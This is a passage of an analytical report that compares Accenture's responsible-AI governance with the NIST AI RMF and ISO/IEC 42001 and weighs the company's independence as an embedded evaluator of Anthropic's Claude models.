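Stanford researchers and Accenture repeated the survey with 1,500 companies in January and February 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Organizational maturity rose notably, while operational maturity lagged behind.

The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide written with Accenture, reports that the overall share of companies at the practice stage rose from 14% to 19%, and that a few companies, less than 1%, were now pioneers. The share at the lowest stage also rose, from 8% to 14%, though the guide's text doesn't mention this. If the stages are numbered from 1 to 4, the average company was at about 2.1 in both years.

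Judging by the regional results, a change in which companies responded could explain much of the movement. In 2024 Latin America had the lowest average organizational score of any region, and in 2025 it had the largest share of companies in the top two overall stages, at 32%. These are different measures, and companies in the region may have improved quickly, but the 2025 figure is based on only 104 of them.

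Answers about AI risk also vary a lot between surveys. In the 2025 round, 51% of respondents reported that AI had made unintended decisions in the past two years. In a McKinsey survey cited in the same chapter of the AI Index, only 8% of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident in the past year. McKinsey covered a shorter period, included smaller companies and counted only incidents that caused actual harm, but a gap this large shows that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

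*Leapfrog with responsible AI* (Luthra, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025), a report on Asia-Pacific companies, reuses the survey answers from early 2024, so it isn't a new round. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the AI Index for 2026 cited a McKinsey maturity survey with its own four levels. That survey's global average of 2.3 can't be added to the Accenture series.

### Accenture's place on its own scale

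Accenture sells help in moving up the scale, and it illustrates the first two stages with other companies, including the healthcare client whose AI applications went through risk screening. An Asian manufacturer illustrates the first stage. According to the 2024 report, a new playbook had "cut in half" the time the manufacturer's staff needed for an AI ethics checklist. Luthra and colleagues describe what appears to be the same project, at the Japanese company Konica Minolta, but they write that the changes "are expected to" bring the 50% saving.

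Accenture uses its own program as the example of the third stage. Its definition of that stage includes regular audits and continuous monitoring of AI. The example covers leadership, principles, risk assessment, testing and training. It doesn't mention audits or monitoring, though Accenture describes monitoring elsewhere. According to a footnote, the companies in the examples have achieved "major elements" of their stage, so some elements may be missing.

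Accenture gives no score for itself and doesn't say which kind of maturity its grade refers to. In the 2024 survey, 72% of large companies were at the practice stage or higher for organizational maturity, so that grade would be ordinary, but the same grade for operational maturity would put Accenture in the top 7%.

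## Comparison with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Accenture helped create the maturity scale it rates itself on, so outside standards are a better test. The two most useful are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization.

When a company calls its program "aligned" with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, it may mean only that the program has similar parts, that it meets every requirement, or that an outside auditor has certified it. For instance, a company that assesses the risks of each new AI system has a program that partly matches ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't meet the standard if it never repeats an assessment after a system changes. Another company might meet every requirement without hiring an auditor to confirm it.

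### The four functions

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Companies can follow it more or less closely, but it has no pass mark and NIST doesn't certify anyone.

NIST divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which it breaks down into 72 outcomes. Governing means setting policies, roles and training for all of a company's AI and keeping an inventory of its systems. A company that wanted to buy the applicant-ranking tool from the earlier example would map the setting by working out what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring would include comparing how often the tool shortlists men and women, and NIST wants people who didn't build a system to help assess it. The company would manage the risks by deciding whether to use the tool, dealing with the worst problems first and keeping a way to turn it off.

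The NIST framework lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. One company might accept a hiring tool that shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate, while another insists on 90%, and both could be following the framework. An engineer who finds Accenture's fairness principle too vague therefore won't find a numerical threshold in the NIST framework either.

In its 2021 letter to NIST, Accenture suggested adding sustainability, including "minimal impact to the environment", to the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The 2023 version of the framework has an outcome on measuring the environmental impact of AI, which is the clearest counterpart to Accenture's sustainability principle. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST dropped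 the environmental outcome, Accenture's principle would lose that counterpart, though the framework's four functions could stay as they are.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an organization either meets or doesn't. Senior management has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide enough money and staff. The organization must also carry out a risk assessment, to identify anything that could upset its objectives for AI, and an impact assessment, to work out the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For a hiring tool, the risks might include a lawsuit, while the impact assessment would deal with the applicants who lose a chance at a job.

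An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. An organization can leave some out, but its statement of applicability must list the controls it uses and justify leaving out the others.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization must hold internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors, and its senior management must review how the whole management system is doing. If the organization finds that it has broken one of its own rules, it must correct the problem, look for the cause and check that the fix worked. A well-written policy isn't enough to meet these requirements, because an auditor will want to see the records.

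### Accenture's letters to NIST

Accenture tried to influence the NIST framework while NIST was still writing it. It sent a letter in September 2021 in response to a general request for ideas. In August 2022, it commented on the second draft and wrote that the first two drafts were "directly in-line with Accenture's approach to Responsible AI" (Accenture, 2022).

Accenture claimed only a resemblance. Its letter praised NIST's drafts and did not report on an examination of Accenture's own program, which the company introduced that same year. The letter also links to a page about the AI ethics and governance services that Accenture sold, so the "approach" may have been what it offered clients rather than the rules for its own AI. Accenture predicted that governments would eventually require much of what NIST recommended, and said that prompt attention to the drafts was therefore "in our commercial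 interests".

Accenture also thanked NIST for adopting its suggestion of a companion playbook, which gives practical steps for reaching the framework's outcomes. Accenture probably proposed the playbook between its two letters, since in the 2021 letter it requested sample frameworks and maturity models but not a playbook. In 2022 it wanted separate versions for lawyers and top executives, because the draft playbook mainly suited technologists.

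In another request, which bears directly on Rotterdam, Accenture asked for guidance on the risks of buying, supplying and using AI throughout its life, comparing this to product liability in manufacturing. That is a demanding comparison for a supplier to choose, because a manufacturer can remain liable for a defective design long after the sale. Accenture's seven principles leave its duties unclear after it hands over a system.

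Accenture thought NIST's 2022 draft lacked "one key piece", a comparison with the human work that AI replaces. It wanted organizations to weigh the risks of an AI system against those of doing the job by hand, or of people and AI sharing it, and to consider the risks of not using AI at all. This is a good point, because anyone who objects to a hiring tool's bias should also want to know how biased the recruiters were. But the comparison is difficult because few companies have measured their recruiters' errors. The errors also differ in kind. Twenty recruiters have different prejudices, so a candidate rejected by one may get past another, while a single tool can reject the same kind of person every time. NIST's final version includes a short passage on the need for a human baseline and the difficulty of setting one. Many organizations commented on the drafts, so it is unclear whether Accenture's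 letter prompted the passage.

Accenture also objected to a line in the draft playbook advising organizations to design AI systems "after non-AI solutions are considered". It feared that readers would think they had to rule out every other approach first, which might push them toward manual work in all situations. That reading seems strained, because considering an option doesn't mean exhausting it. Accenture also earns money from installing AI, which gives it a reason to object. The objection is somewhat at odds with its other request, since a company that properly compares an AI system with the human process has already considered a non-AI solution.

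Rotterdam shows why it matters to consider alternatives before committing to AI. If the model's 50% improvement on random selection applied to the 21% of random checks that found violations, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 violations with the model and 210 with random selection. Someone could reasonably decide that finding 105 more violations justified a complex model, or that it didn't justify flagging people with poor Dutch twice as often. That choice is easier to make before signing a contract and training staff. NIST kept the idea in its final framework, where one outcome under "manage" involves taking viable non-AI alternatives into account.

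### How the program compares

The table compares the four elements of Accenture's compliance program with both frameworks, using the 2023 version of NIST's. The matches and ratings are inferences and do not come from Accenture. "Strong" means Accenture describes doing the kind of thing the framework covers, and "partial" means it describes only some of it or is too vague to tell.

| Accenture's element | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
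|---|---|---|
| Governance and principles | Govern: strong on roles, policies and training | Leadership and AI policy: strong. Scope of the management system: nothing public |
| Risk screening and risk assessment | Map: partial. Accenture sorts uses by risk, but its weighing of non-AI alternatives isn't public | Risk assessment: strong. Impact assessment: partial, since a principle calls for understanding effects on people |
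| Testing, controls and purchasing | Measure: partial. Accenture has testing tools, but no measures or thresholds are public | Controls: partial. Statement of applicability: nothing public |
| Monitoring | Measure and manage: partial. Accenture checks systems in use, but rules for switching one off aren't public | Monitoring: strong. Management review: partial. Internal audit and corrective action: nothing public |

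Even a strong match shows only what Accenture says it does, not how well it does it. Still, a company that copied the NIST framework's broad outline would probably end up with something like these four elements, and Accenture had most of them in 2021, before the framework existed.

Accenture's program matches the frameworks less closely toward the bottom of the table, where they call for evidence that the rules work. Management review gets a partial mark because the board's Audit Committee receives a report at least once a year, which is related to a review by senior management but not equivalent. Internal audit is the more serious gap. Accenture says it monitors the compliance program itself, which may include audits under another name. But most of the executives who oversee the program also help build or sell AI, so it matters whether the people who check it are impartial. In 2021, Accenture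 listed overconfidence in AI systems "without proper accountability/audit mechanisms" among the greatest challenges in managing AI risk.

### Whether Accenture has a certificate

As of August 2026, Accenture's governance page lists security and privacy certificates but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Two competitors have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certification: the technology services company Cognizant in 2024 and Boston Consulting Group in 2026. Companies tend to advertise such certificates because they help win contracts, so the omission is some evidence that Accenture has no company-wide certificate.

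Accenture may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that its website doesn't list, because web pages go out of date and a certificate can cover a single office, product or subsidiary that a general page would omit. It might also meet the whole standard without having asked for an audit. In the 2021 letter, Accenture backed voluntary standards because they can "create and safeguard trust", so it presumably doesn't object to them in principle. A client can ask Accenture for a certificate and check its scope.

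The scope of a certificate would matter a great deal. If a delivery center with 500 employees earned one, Accenture could truthfully say that it had ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the certificate would cover fewer than one in a thousand of its 814,000 people.

A company-wide certificate would be much more useful, because an auditor would have read the internal policies that Accenture keeps private, interviewed staff and checked a sample of records to see whether they followed the rules. The auditor would normally return every year and repeat the full audit after three. The certificate would address several of the points marked "nothing public" in the table, even if Accenture never published the documents, because someone outside the company would have seen them.

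The certificate would be weak evidence that any particular AI system was fair or accurate. The standard covers how an organization manages its AI, and it doesn't set an acceptable error rate. In the hiring example, Accenture could set the cutoff for women's shortlisting rate at 80% or 90% and pass the audit either way, as long as it had a proper process for choosing the cutoff and followed it. The auditor would also see only a sample, and Accenture would pay the auditor's fee.

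Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates these limits. It announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. It has since decided that it also needs outsiders to examine its models and safety practices, and Accenture is one of the companies it chose.

### Accenture as an evaluator

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic dates from September 18, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate Claude models and red-team them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They will also test the safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

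Anthropic calls this "embedded" evaluation because the evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic says they can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. This goes beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because the evaluators examine the models as well as the company's procedures.

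Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and says that pooled or government money would be better but isn't available yet.

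The problem goes beyond the payment. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. It also announced a jointly funded center inside Accenture to design new products for clients. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, Accenture might have to warn clients about a product that thousands of its own employees had trained to install.

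On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluation organizations published an open letter that has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) doesn't mention Accenture, but one of its conditions is that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they examine, and by any ordinary reading Accenture doesn't meet it.

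Anthropic's own test is looser. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) defines independence as not holding equity in the company being evaluated or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a decent case that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Its $1 billion investment comes to about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annual revenue, and it also works with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported. Whether Accenture depends on Anthropic operationally is less clear, since it writes so much of its software with Claude Code that a falling-out would be disruptive.

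Financial auditing has faced the same conflict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until the two split in 2000.

One useful safeguard Anthropic describes is that Accenture won't be the only evaluator. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and it also works with SecureBio. If METR found a serious problem in a model that Accenture had approved, Accenture would look careless or worse, which should encourage it to be thorough.

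But the safeguard works only if both evaluators examine the same things and can publish what they find. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. When it announced the work with Accenture, Anthropic said many details of embedded evaluation were still being worked out. A firm right to publish matters more for Accenture than for METR, because readers have more reason to check the work of an evaluator with large commercial ties.

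The nonprofits also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. It notes that the chief executive of one such member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some of the letter's signatories also run organizations that could compete with Accenture for evaluation work, so they might gain from a rule that excluded Accenture.

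A past job at an AI company is a weaker conflict of interest than a current business selling that company's products, but it is also harder to address. Accenture could reduce its own conflict fairly easily by publishing how much it earns from work involving Claude and making sure that nobody who sells that work decides the evaluators' pay or approves their findings.
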